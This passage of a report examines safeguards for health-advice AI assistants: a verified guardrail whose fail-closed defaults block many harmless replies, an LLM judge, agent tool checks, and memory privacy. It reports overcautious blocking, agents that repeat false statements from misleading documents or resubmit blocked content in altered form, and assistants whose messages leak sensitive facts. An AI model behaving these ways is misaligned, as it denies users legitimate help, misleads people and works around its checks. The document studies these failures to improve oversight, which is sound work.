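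The code also calculates severity, which is "crisis" if any one of four signals is present: signs of intended harm to oneself or others, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about quantities of medication. Otherwise, severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for impaired functioning, each ranging from none to high.

When the model can't determine a fact, the code fills in the more cautious value. It treats an unknown crisis signal as present, unknown distress or impairment as high, an unknown context as self-harm, and an unknown referral in the reply as absent. This guardrail takes its facts from each exchange and keeps no lasting record of the user, but its rules still depend on an extractor, as the amoxicillin rule does.

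### What the proof covers

Lyu and colleagues checked the rules with Z3, a solver that can prove that a logical statement holds for every possible input. One of the seven theorems it proved is that severity reaches "crisis" exactly when at least one of the four signals is present. Another is that disordered eating without a crisis never triggers the crisis-resource rule, an exception that one of the clinicians requested. A separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome, that every rule can fire, and that a reply passes only when no rule fires.

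These checks are useful because rules change. If an edit accidentally cancelled the exception for disordered eating, the solver would catch the mistake within seconds, before any user was affected.

The guardrail uses an extractor *e* to turn the conversation *C* into facts, then applies rules *g* to those facts to produce a verdict, *g*(*e*(*C*)). Z3 proves properties of *g* for every possible set of facts, but it doesn't check *e*. Suppose a user hints at suicide and the extractor answers "no" to all four crisis signals. The rules then correctly return a verdict of no crisis for those facts, and all seven theorems still hold. The fail-closed default doesn't help, because "no" is a definite answer. Lyu and colleagues warn that this could happen when the risk shows only across several messages.

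The extractor often made mistakes. Lyu and colleagues compared its combined crisis signal with clinicians' judgements of which messages made crisis resources relevant. The signal was present for 83.3% of the relevant messages and absent for only 60.5% of the others. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the extractor's accuracy, because the clinicians judged whether crisis resources were relevant, not whether each extracted fact was true.

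The text search is exact but narrow. It fails a reply that tells the user to call a crisis line without giving the number, and it would also fail one that gave a British user the correct British number.

### The price of failing closed

To measure needless blocking, the researchers used 500 health prompts that sound risky but that at least four of seven safety models had classified as harmless. They scored the same prompts and replies before and after the guardrail's final revision. The number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

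The main cause was a change of wording. The revision narrowed the definition of acute distress, and the team reworded the extraction prompt to match. In 56 conversations, the model then left acute distress undetermined, the default treated the unknown as a crisis, and the guardrail blocked the reply. Only one of the 500 outcomes changed when the researchers applied the new rules to the old facts, but the guardrail still blocked 74 replies when they applied the old rules to the new facts.

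The revision had looked better on the clinician-labelled messages, where the share of irrelevant messages without a crisis signal rose from 27.6% to 60.5%. A team that tested only on those messages would have missed the extra blocking.

Lyu and colleagues then recalculated the 500 outcomes under two other policies, using the same facts.

| How the guardrail treats an undetermined fact | Blocked | Sent to a person | Reply shown |
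|---|---|---|---|
| As if the danger were present (the policy used) | 80 | 0 | 420, of which 56 unchanged |
| As if the danger were absent | 24 | 0 | 476, of which 471 unchanged |
| A person reviews every conversation that has one | 13 | 431 | 56 |

No company could easily afford to have people review 86% of conversations. A cheaper policy would be to send a conversation to a person only when the unknown fact decides whether the guardrail blocks the reply. That would be 56 conversations (80 − 24), or about one in nine. The study didn't test this policy, and one in nine is still a lot to review for a popular assistant.

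The table shows only the downsides of each policy, because the prompts were meant to be harmless. It can't show how many real crises each policy would catch, and Lyu and colleagues say they have no evidence either way. The clinicians saw the downsides and kept the fail-closed default. That choice is defensible when a missed crisis could end in a death, but it is based on principle rather than a measured benefit.

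Some of the interventions a fail-closed policy causes may be avoidable. In 359 conversations, the guardrail added a referral line only because the model had left distress or impairment undetermined. The extraction prompt didn't specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "undetermined", and a blank allergy field is ambiguous in the same way. On a different sample of 294 conversations, treating unknown facts as harmless changed just two outcomes, while reviewing every unknown would have diverted 42 conversations. The number of interventions under a fail-closed policy therefore depends heavily on how often the extractor leaves a fact undetermined.

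It also depends on what the guardrail does to the reply. An unneeded referral line is a small nuisance, but the crisis-resource rule discards the whole reply. Adding the crisis number to the existing reply would make a false alarm much less disruptive, but would work poorly if the reply itself were harmful. Since only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, Lyu and colleagues conclude that the guardrail isn't ready for users.

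### Letting a model judge the whole conversation

A company could give a second model the conversation, the reply and the text of the rules, and ask which rules the reply breaks, without first recording facts about the user. The second model can use information that a record might have no field for, such as the religious fast of a user who takes insulin. It also reads the conversation directly, so no facts are lost in copying them to a record.

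Lyu and colleagues tested this design on the 294 conversations, using the same Llama model as the judge. The two designs reached the same final outcome in only 104 of them (35.4%).

| | Extracted facts and rules | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms about crisis resources | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed crisis-resource violations | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies in conversations sampled as benign | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
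| Replies flagged as lacking a crisis number that they contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Outcomes that changed between runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The first two rows cover only the 94 conversations that have clinicians' labels. The judge was faster and raised fewer false alarms, which are important advantages. Thirteen violations are too few to show whether one design misses more than the other.

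The judge did badly on the simplest part of the task, flagging 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911. The same model, used as an extractor, identified a recognised crisis resource in 54 of those 55 replies, so it could evidently find the number but didn't apply the rule correctly. The judge still flagged 54 replies when it was allowed to explain its reasoning.

This comparison isn't quite fair to the judge, which didn't receive the result of the text search. A company could easily provide that result, or use code to overrule the judge when it reports that a number is missing but the reply contains it. Even after the researchers made that correction and combined the judge's answers the same way as the guardrail's, the two designs agreed on at most 41.5% of conversations. The test also used a single prompt and a model that is now old, and a current model might well make fewer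 of these mistakes.

The designs differ most in what an auditor can see afterwards. For each verdict, the guardrail records which rule decided it, which other rules fired, and which facts the default filled in. In the amoxicillin case, the log might show that the allergy was undetermined, that the default treated it as present, and that the penicillin rule then blocked the reply. An auditor can compare the facts with the conversation and trace a wrong fact to the extractor, or an unwanted verdict based on correct facts to the rule. Lyu and colleagues also reran old stored facts under new rules, without calling the model again, to trace the extra blocking to the reworded prompt.

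The judge gives a verdict on each rule and, if the company requests one, an explanation. When its verdict changed between runs, its output didn't identify which fact or rule had caused the change. To check the judge's 106 findings under the non-reinforcement rule, the first author had to read a sample of the replies. Of the 20 in the sample, 19 contained neither a numeric target nor any approval of the behaviour. The other was a real violation, and the guardrail's log showed that it had missed the violation because it wrongly answered "no" to the question about numeric targets.

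That log was useful only because somebody already knew the right answer. An auditor who reads the sixteen facts without the conversation cannot tell that one of them is false. Nobody has yet tested whether such logs help an independent auditor find errors. A sensible compromise is to use rules for the dangers a company can specify, with a judge as a second check for the rest, and to keep the transcript for auditing both.

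### When the assistant can act

An agent that writes to a medical record can do harm even if no one reads its reply. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents whose software tools returned errors, outdated results or another patient's data. MedGuard sits between the agent and its tools and checks that retrieved data are current and belong to the right patient. If the agent tries to save an order and receives no confirmation, MedGuard checks whether the order is in the record before it tries again.

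Looking up a fact is often better than any default. In 60 cases where the software had saved the order but the confirmation got lost, one model created 51 duplicates by simply retrying, while MedGuard created none. But the lookup depends on a current record. When the researchers delayed when the order appeared in the record, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 cases.

MedGuard raised success rates under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on tasks that the models could do when there were no faults. The results were less consistent on a harder set of tasks, which required acting on data from an outside source.

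| Outcome on the harder tasks | Qwen3.5-9B alone | With MedGuard | GPT-OSS-20B alone | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes to the record | 12 of 435 | 0 of 435 | 62 of 435 | 0 of 435 |
| Successes when tools failed | 481 of 732 | 297 of 732 | 519 of 732 | 726 of 732 |

MedGuard removed the unsafe changes for both models, but Qwen also completed far fewer tasks. Even when every tool worked, its successes fell from 125 to 69 of 138. The likely reason, based on the researchers' inspection of the logs, is that MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general statement that verification had failed, so Qwen kept repeating the same invalid request and never saved the order. Zhan and colleagues haven't tested a version with better messages. Still, a safeguard that blocks an action for lack of a fact should name the fact, because a message such as "penicillin allergy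 not asked" shows the agent what to do next.

Zhan and colleagues point out that a fall in unsafe outcomes can mean that the agent completed fewer actions. A safeguard that blocked everything would have a perfect safety score, so a company should always report completed tasks alongside the safety score. MedGuard didn't always improve safety. In the main test, unsafe changes by Llama-3.1-8B rose from 125 to 174 of 202 with MedGuard.

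Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues studied facts that are present but wrong in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, prepared documents for simulated patients in 48 scenarios. Forty-three of these also had a version with a plausible false statement, such as a letter from another hospital that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Before each action, the software applied permissions only, permissions plus eleven fixed rules, or those rules plus a model that checked the agent's statements against the sources.

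| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a checking model | 13.2% |

The two safeguards together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The improvement from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. With both on, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended in a high-severity error.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of those episodes, so they usually hadn't overlooked anything, and 58% of the serious false statements they then wrote cited it as the source. The rules could confirm that a cited letter existed, was current and concerned the right patient, but a letter naming the wrong side passes all three tests. Similarly, a quotation and a date in a state record show where a fact came from and when, but not whether it is correct. A larger checking model didn't reduce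 errors in the two agents the researchers tried it with. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and having a person confirm before the agent closes a task.

The rules in this study also failed closed by default, rejecting any claim about a report's status or a completed event if nobody had written a check for it. That default caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks when the rules ran alone. With both safeguards on, only 32% of blocks were justified. The agents could revise a blocked action and try again, so their task success didn't measurably fall, but in a hospital many of those blocks would take up somebody's time. Even with a justified block, a high-severity error remained in 41 of 170 episodes, for example because the agent deleted the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

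### When people stop reading warnings

A warning doesn't protect anyone if its reader has learned to dismiss it, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at one Alabama hospital received in 2023 and found that the prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. That is an extreme case, since a review cited in the paper found override rates from 44% to 97%.

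Most of the alerts had little value. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, usually after somebody had recorded the allergy. Patients who had any alerts had an average of 11.1.

Overriding an alert is often the right decision. AHRQ PSNet summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which independent reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 63.4% to 100% across studies. The danger is that clinicians start to dismiss every alert in the same way. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about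 milder ones. Doctors there told the researchers that they often see the alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past them.

Repetition seems to be part of the cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each extra reminder per visit, such as a vaccine prompt, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, but newly introduced reminders didn't become less effective with time. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the study couldn't show much about those. But Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, found that clinicians at two Boston hospitals overrode 77.4% of first allergy alerts and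 89.7% of repeats.

A fuller record can make this worse, because each new entry is something else for the rules to match. If a user mentions that codeine once made them feel sick, a careful extractor will save the remark, and a rule that covers related drugs may then warn about morphine and oxycodone every time they come up. Only about a third of the reactions behind the Boston alerts might have been caused by the immune system. A safeguard designed to avoid omissions should save every mention of a reaction, but the extra warnings are a real drawback.

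Recording more detail about each entry can reduce the number of alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that hospitals could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts if the software took account of drugs that the patient had already received. They assume, without having verified it, that those patients tolerated the drugs. The extractor can therefore keep saving every reaction, as long as the safeguard bases its response on the reaction's type and severity. For example, it should block a drug that made the patient's throat close, but may only need to show a note for one that caused nausea.

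Users of an assistant can tire of warnings too. The mental-health guardrail added a referral line to 73% of its replies to mostly harmless prompts, and people who saw it that often would probably stop reading it. A reviewer who receives hundreds of harmless cases a day would probably tire of them too.

### Defaults for the amoxicillin rule

The table gives a possible policy for an assistant that provides information but can't order medicines. No study has tested these defaults together.

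| State of the allergy field | What the software does with a draft that names amoxicillin |
|---|---|
| Severe reaction to a penicillin | Blocks the draft and gives the reason |
| Possible reaction, drug unknown | Removes amoxicillin, and tells the user to describe the reaction to the dentist |
| Two entries conflict | Holds the draft and asks which is right, showing the user both |
| Not asked | Holds the draft and asks |
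| Asked, user doesn't know or didn't answer | Sends the draft with a specific warning |
| Some messages not yet processed | Runs the extractor on them, then checks again |
| No known reaction, recently confirmed | Sends the draft |

If the assistant could order the drug, the fifth row should change to a pharmacist's review. In every row, the software should log the state of the field and the action it took, so that the company can count how often each default applies. The company could then notice a sudden rise in undetermined facts, like the one that followed the reworded prompt, before users complained.

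## Assigning responsibility for the record

A log that counts undetermined allergy fields is useful only if somebody has the job of reading it. A person or a program also has to add, confirm and review the allergy entry, and perhaps eventually retire it. Hospitals and clinics have divided such work among many people for decades, often without deciding who was responsible for it.

### When everyone may write and nobody has to

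*Accurately describing drug allergies and adverse drug reactions*, an Australian consensus study, lists the people who commonly enter allergies in health records: allergists, other specialists, trainee doctors, nurses, GPs, pharmacists and sometimes patients. Fernando, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Approaches to Recording Drug Allergies in Electronic Health Records*, interviewed 21 clinicians and other specialists in the UK and visited four general practices in England. The GPs all preferred to enter allergies themselves, and one let nobody else do it. In hospitals, nurses, pharmacists and doctors all made entries, using different criteria. One pharmacist recalled nurses recording diarrhoea after penicillin as an allergy, although it is a side effect. An anaesthetist complained that most patients had several conflicting records.

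The GPs also disagreed about whether to delete wrong entries. One deleted them because they kept setting off warnings, but another was reluctant to because they had been valid when recorded. Retiring an entry without deleting it would satisfy both. More worryingly, several GPs weren't sure whether the way they recorded an allergy affected the warnings they later saw. An assistant's users are in a worse position, since many won't know that a rule uses the record.

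These interviews are old, and many of the participants had a special interest in the subject, so they show how errors arise but not how often. Studies of the problem list, the part of an EHR that names a patient's main conditions, give a fuller picture of who maintains it. For *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists*, Wright, Maloney and Feblowitz (2011) spent 264 hours observing and interviewing 63 clinicians around Boston. Many specialists thought the list was the primary care doctor's job, and primary care doctors mostly agreed but expected specialists to help. Many clinicians were also uncomfortable changing a colleague's entry, and one primary care doctor, who called the list "my baby", would have been furious if a specialist had deleted anything. The hospital group didn't require anyone to use the list. At the researchers' own institution, the list included diabetes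 for only 62% of the patients who had the disease.

Some of the clinicians had seen colleagues deliberately type misspelled entries, such as "diabetees", so that the software would stop sending reminders. This evidence is only anecdotal, but an assistant's user has the same motive, and someone tired of warnings about penicillin can delete the allergy from the record.

In *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record*, Holmes, Brown and colleagues (2012) surveyed 111 practitioners at two Boston hospitals about invented cases. In one, a patient with a broken leg tells a nurse on her medication round that he forgot to mention his haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly.

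| What the nurse should do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Add haemophilia to the problem list | 22.7% |
| Tell the doctor, and recommend adding it | 60.8% |
| Tell the doctor, and assume the doctor will add it | 14.4% |
| Something else | 2.1% |

Three quarters of the respondents would leave the entry to a second person, who has to remember it after the conversation. Only a third of those invited took part, and nearly all of them were doctors, so nurses might well answer differently. The reluctance seems to be about rank, because 93.8% would let a nurse practitioner add a patient's asthma in a similar case. It is better to let whoever hears a safety fact make a provisional entry and have somebody more qualified check it afterwards.

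In *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 103 studies from the past decade and found that responsibility for the problem list still varied from place to place. They report that 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions are missing from these lists. In one of the studies, which covered 362,436 patients, a clinician's confirmation of having reviewed the list was not associated with shorter or less repetitive lists, which suggests that requiring confirmation isn't enough. Nair and colleagues recommend a team with explicit roles, but their review didn't grade the quality of the studies and can't show that this works better.

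### Comparing lists at each handover

Medication reconciliation is the closest thing health care has to a routine for correcting a record. When a patient enters hospital, moves to another ward or goes home, staff compare the medicines the patient was taking with the ones they are about to prescribe, then resolve every difference.

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require each hospital to collect a list of the patient's current medicines and have "a qualified individual, identified by the hospital" compare it with the medicines ordered there. The hospital must also give patients a written list when they leave and explain why it matters, for example by telling them to update it whenever a medicine changes. Because complete information is often hard to get from patients, the hospital only has to make a good-faith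 effort to collect it and doesn't have to guarantee that the patient's list is true.

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, cite an average medication reconciliation time of 46 minutes per patient at admission to internal medicine and 92 minutes in geriatrics. Their software, RightRx, shortened the job by fetching each patient's dispensed medicines from the Quebec public insurer and displaying them beside the hospital's list. Staff couldn't finalise a discharge prescription until they had dealt with every medicine, and they had to choose a reason for each one they stopped or changed. On surgical wards, the share of patients whose lists staff reconciled rose from 0.7% to 80.7%.

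The researchers then randomly assigned two hospital units to RightRx and two to usual care, and followed 3,491 patients for 30 days after discharge. Unexplained differences between the lists affected 26.4% of patients with RightRx and 56.0% without it. The gap was even larger for omitted medicines, at 7.9% with RightRx and 42.9% without it. But 4.6% of the RightRx patients had an adverse drug event (an injury related to a medicine), compared with 4.0% of the others.

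The trial doesn't prove that accurate lists are useless. It had only four units, so its estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from cutting the odds of injury by two-thirds to raising them by nearly half. Community pharmacists and family doctors may also have corrected the mistakes before they did any harm. Often nobody is there to correct a chat assistant's record in this way, so an error in it could matter more.

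Results from other trials are mixed. In *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, a non-randomised study, discrepancies affected 65.7% of patients after reconciliation and 79.8% without it, but readmissions hardly differed. *Impact of pharmacist-supported transition of care services*, a review, pooled two randomised trials with 801 patients and found 66% lower odds of a preventable adverse drug event. Patients in those two trials knew which care they had received and reported events themselves, and the trials' results differed considerably.

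*Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization* (Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial, covered 6,478 hospital stays by older patients, most of whom took many medicines. In the pharmacist group, pharmacists reviewed the medicines, reconciled them at discharge, taught patients about them and phoned afterwards. Within 30 days, 25.6% of this group made an unplanned return to hospital, compared with 26.4% under usual care. Usual care already included reconciliation at admission, so the trial tested only the effect of the additional services. The least common core service reached only 42% of the pharmacist group, and staff most often fell short in contacting patients' family doctors and pharmacies.

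A company should therefore expect list comparison to improve the record, but shouldn't promise that it will prevent injuries. The rule most worth copying is that staff can't finish until they have resolved each difference. For example, if an assistant imports a health record that lists no allergies, but the user has reported an amoxicillin allergy, the software shouldn't complete the import until somebody has resolved the conflict.

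### Who should own the entry

Four parties could plausibly be responsible for an assistant's record. Two of them are the provider, the company that makes the AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, such as a pharmacy chain.

| Candidate | Strongest case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| User | Was there when their throat closed, and has the most to lose | May be ill or busy, or not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin |
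| Deployer | Chooses the rules, and knows what the assistant is for | Usually can't inspect or repair the extractor |
| Provider | Controls extraction and memory, so one repair protects every user | Doesn't know which facts each deployer's rules need |
| Health professional | Can judge whether a reaction was an allergy, and answers to a regulator | Costs time, and may sign without checking |

The evidence for relying on users is weak. *Patient and family engagement interventions in primary care patient safety (2025)* pooled six trials of involving patients in preventing adverse drug events. The odds of these events were 14% lower, but the result was compatible with no effect, and the reviewers rated its certainty as very low. Pevnick and colleagues found the clearest benefit from a pharmacist's help among patients who scored low on understanding their medicines and taking them as directed.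 With that help, 18.3% of these patients returned to the same hospital, compared with 28.8% without it. However, pharmacists had scored more patients in the group they were helping, so the two sets of low scorers may not be comparable. If the result is right, the patients least able to maintain a medication list benefit most from having someone else maintain it.

However, answering one question about a reaction is much less work than checking a whole record. An assistant can reasonably ask a user to confirm an entry, but it shouldn't rely on them to notice that one is missing, because someone with a painful tooth infection won't read through a list of memories before asking for help.

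The deployer and the provider each have information the other lacks. If the extractor drops the amoxicillin remark, the deployer sees only an empty field. The provider can find the fault by comparing the record with the transcript, but it may not know that the deployer has a penicillin rule. Their contract should require the deployer to list the facts its rules need, and the provider to report whether it has processed each message and how often its extractor misses those facts. When one company does both jobs, as with ChatGPT, its two teams still need the same agreement.

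A professional's judgement is most useful when somebody wants to remove an allergy from the record or when two entries conflict. In the trial by Pevnick and colleagues, the pharmacist's work took a median of 67 minutes and cost about $101 per stay. That work covered far more than one allergy, but it shows why no general assistant could have a pharmacist approve every entry. Approval after only a cursory check could even do harm, because other people would trust the entry more.

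Making any one of the four parties responsible for the whole record would leave a serious gap. It is better to divide the work by task and, for each task, name one party who must make sure it gets done, even if several may do it.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for keeping that data accurate. The controller can be the deployer, the provider or both, depending on who actually makes those decisions. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed, normally within a month of asking. Article 19 requires the controller to tell anyone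 who received the data about a correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that marks an allergy as no longer current in one data store but leaves it active in another could easily breach these duties.

The right to correction helps only users who know that something is wrong. If the extractor dropped a user's remark, that user has a right to have the record completed but no reason to check it. The law also judges accuracy by the purpose of the data. The entry "The user reports that amoxicillin made their throat close" stays accurate even if a test later rules out an allergy, but "allergic to penicillin" does not. This is a legal reason to record the source of every entry.

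The EU AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that any input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose (Article 26). This wording fits a data set better than one person's allergy field, and it doesn't include accuracy. The Act counts emergency patient triage systems and many AI medical devices as high-risk, but a general chat assistant isn't high-risk just because people ask it about medicines. The original text applied the duty from August 2026 to uses such as triage and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. EU institutions have since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and on that timetable the duty doesn't bind anyone yet.

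Official guidance on AI scribes puts the responsibility on the people who use them. Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, holds practitioners responsible for checking the accuracy of any record a scribe produces. NHS England's 2025 guidance also says staff should review the output before anyone acts on it. It warns that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims, because the courts have decided few cases about AI. This approach assumes a clinician reads the draft. With a consumer assistant, often only the user could read the entry, and the user has no professional duty to check it and may not know it exists.

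### What users can see and change

The major AI assistants give users some control over the information stored about them. ChatGPT users can view a list of saved memories in settings, delete one or all of them, or turn the feature off. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past chats without adding anything to that list, so an allergy mentioned in an old chat might influence a reply without appearing on the list. Anthropic's Claude writes a summary of what it has learned about the user, which the user can read and edit.

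These controls suit a user who wants to remove something. They are less helpful for finding an omission, because a list of assorted memories has no set place for allergies, so nothing shows that they are missing. A short page headed "Facts we use to keep you safe", with an allergy line that reads "not asked", would make the omission obvious.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a separate space for health questions and connected medical records. Users can view and delete its memories, and OpenAI promised at launch that ordinary chats could not access them. This protects privacy but limits what a safeguard can do. A user who mentions a nut allergy in the health space and later asks for a macaron recipe in an ordinary chat gets no benefit from the earlier remark unless a separate check can read both conversations.

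### Privacy against completeness

A safeguard works best when the record is full and lasts for years, but privacy law favors storing less data for less time. The GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary, so a record too thin for its purpose also fails the test. The entry "antibiotic allergy", for example, reveals something about the user's health but barely protects them. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection, so a consumer service will usually need the user's explicit consent to store an allergy, and the user must be able to withdraw that consent as easily as they gave it.

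Clinicians and patients see this conflict differently. In the survey by Holmes and colleagues, 99% of respondents would put a patient's anorexia on a list that all the patient's other doctors could read, and 75.5% would list depression even if the patient rejected the diagnosis. Yet many people who hid suicidal thoughts or abuse from a clinician did so partly to keep that information out of their record. If users expect an assistant to store everything, some will tell it less, and the record will be less complete.

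Stored facts can also reach people the user never meant to tell. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five assistants synthetic memories that included a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or religion. The assistants then handled routine messages about hotels, travel and meals in which nobody needed to know that fact. An assistant might ask a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, and a colleague copied in on the message could work out that the user has diabetes.

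When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model that saw only the messages could infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively, after subtracting lucky guesses. The researchers gave that model three guesses for each message and counted a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the fact, so the risk from one ordinary message is lower, but still much too high for a fact that the user shared only for their own safety.

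An external safeguard offers a partial solution, because the company can make the state record available to the safeguard's rules but not to the model that drafts the messages. But the model then can't use the facts in situations that no rule covers, such as a fast that makes a user's usual insulin dose dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to let the model see safety facts when it is talking to the user, and to withhold them when it writes to anyone else unless the user agrees. The exception is needed because some recipients must know the fact to keep the user safe, such as a restaurant serving a guest with a nut allergy.

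The software must also handle deletion safely. If a user deletes the record of their penicillin allergy for privacy and the field returns to an empty value that the rule treats as "none", the rule will wrongly treat the user as having no allergy. A note that says "allergy deleted" would reveal what the user wanted to remove. The field can instead say "not stored at the user's request", whether or not the user had an allergy. The rule then treats the allergy as undetermined. Before naming amoxicillin, the assistant asks about past reactions, uses the answer for that reply and doesn't save it.

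This works well for allergies, because the question is easy to ask again, but badly for a past overdose, which an assistant can't sensibly ask about whenever somebody mentions painkillers. Deleting the record of an overdose removes some of the user's protection. The company should explain this plainly when the user deletes it, and then respect the choice.

### The amoxicillin entry, task by task

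The table divides the work for a pharmacy chain that offers an assistant built on another company's model. No study has tested this arrangement. The "record lead" is a named employee of the pharmacy chain who is accountable for the state record.

| Task | Who may do it | Who must see that it gets done | Who hears if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the allergy | The user, the extractor or an imported health record | The provider | The provider's engineers, and the record lead if messages remain unprocessed |
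| Confirm it | The user, or a clinician who knows about the reaction | The deployer, through the assistant's questions | The record lead, while the entry stays active |
| Review it when due | The user, with a pharmacist for unclear answers | The deployer | The user, the next time a reply depends on the entry |
| Retire it | A pharmacist or doctor who has seen the test result | The record lead | The provider, if any copy stays active |
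| Restore it | The user, by reporting a new reaction | The provider | The record lead, who asks a pharmacist to check |
| Delete it for privacy | The user alone | The provider, in every copy | The user and the record lead |
| Stop a reply that names amoxicillin | The penicillin rule | The deployer | The user at once, then the record lead and the provider |

Adding an allergy is deliberately easier than retiring one. The user can ask to retire an entry, but a pharmacist has to see the evidence. A service with no pharmacist should leave the entry active. The user can still delete the entry, which leaves the field undetermined rather than falsely indicating no allergy.

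Restoring an entry needs its own row because old labels come back through data exchange as well as conversation. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* describes how a clinician who has removed an allergy may be prompted to add it again because another health system's record still lists it.

If a reply naming amoxicillin reaches this user, the first message should go to them and tell them not to take the drug. The record lead can then find the step that failed and report it to whoever can fix it, either the provider for a dropped remark or the rule's author for a missed brand name.

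Hospitals need to make the same distinction. Lee Qiyu, Harnik and Gore (2025), in *Documentation of Drug and Non‐Drug Allergies in Public Hospital Electronic Health Records*, asked every NHS hospital trust about allergy incidents. Forty-four trusts named possible causes. Three were equally common, at 20.5% each, and different people would have to fix each one: staff had entered the allergy but the system didn't flag it, nobody had looked at the allergy section, or there was a wider system failure.

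Their figures also show why a company shouldn't judge its record lead by the number of reported failures. Trusts with their own allergy service reported about twice as many incidents a year as trusts without one (22.3 against 11.0), most likely because their staff were better at recognising and reporting them. Severity ratings were unreliable too, since staff had classed 48% of 31 anaphylaxis cases involving food and other non-drug allergens as causing little or no harm. A record lead who is blamed for every report will soon receive fewer of them, whether or not users are any safer.

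## Testing the safeguard from conversation to decision

A company can't tell much from reported failures about how many users a safeguard protects, so it has to measure that directly. The best measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard stops. Whether a case is dangerous depends on the user's real situation, not the record. If a user's penicillin allergy was never recorded and the safeguard lets the assistant recommend amoxicillin, that counts as a miss, even if the rule worked perfectly on the data it had.

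### The arithmetic

Suppose 200 users who have had a severe reaction to a penicillin ask which antibiotics treat a tooth infection, and every draft reply names amoxicillin. The safeguard fails open, so it blocks a draft only if the record shows the allergy. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Share of the previous row that passes | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | | 200 |
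| The user has stated the reaction | 0.80 | 160 |
| The extractor has saved it | 0.75 | 120 |
| The entry is current, and the rule can use it | 0.95 | 114 |
| The rule fires and blocks the draft | 0.99 | 113 |

The catch rate is the product of the four shares:

*P*(stated) × *P*(extracted | stated) × *P*(usable | extracted) × *P*(fires | usable) = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.56

The vertical bar means "among cases that passed". No share can be more than 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest share. Extraction alone limits this safeguard to 150 of the 200 users, and losses at the other steps reduce the number to 113.

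A team would gain the least by perfecting the rule, which would then catch 114 users, one more than before. Raising extraction from 0.75 to 0.90 would bring the total to 135. Getting 95% of users to state the reaction, perhaps by asking a better question, would bring it to 134.

These shares can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each is a fraction of the users who passed the step before. The steps might be linked, for example, if users who describe their reaction vaguely cause trouble for both the extractor and the rule. Written as counts, the product is 160/200 × 120/160 × 114/120 × 113/114. The numbers in the middle cancel, leaving 113/200.

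The rates don't cancel if they come from separate studies. Suppose 80 of the 160 users stated their reaction in answer to a direct question, and the extractor saved 76 of those answers (95%). The other 80 mentioned it in passing, and the extractor saved 44 of those remarks (55%). It therefore saved 120 of the 160 reactions, or 75%. A company that used the 95% rate from a study of direct questions would predict 143 catches, 30 too many.

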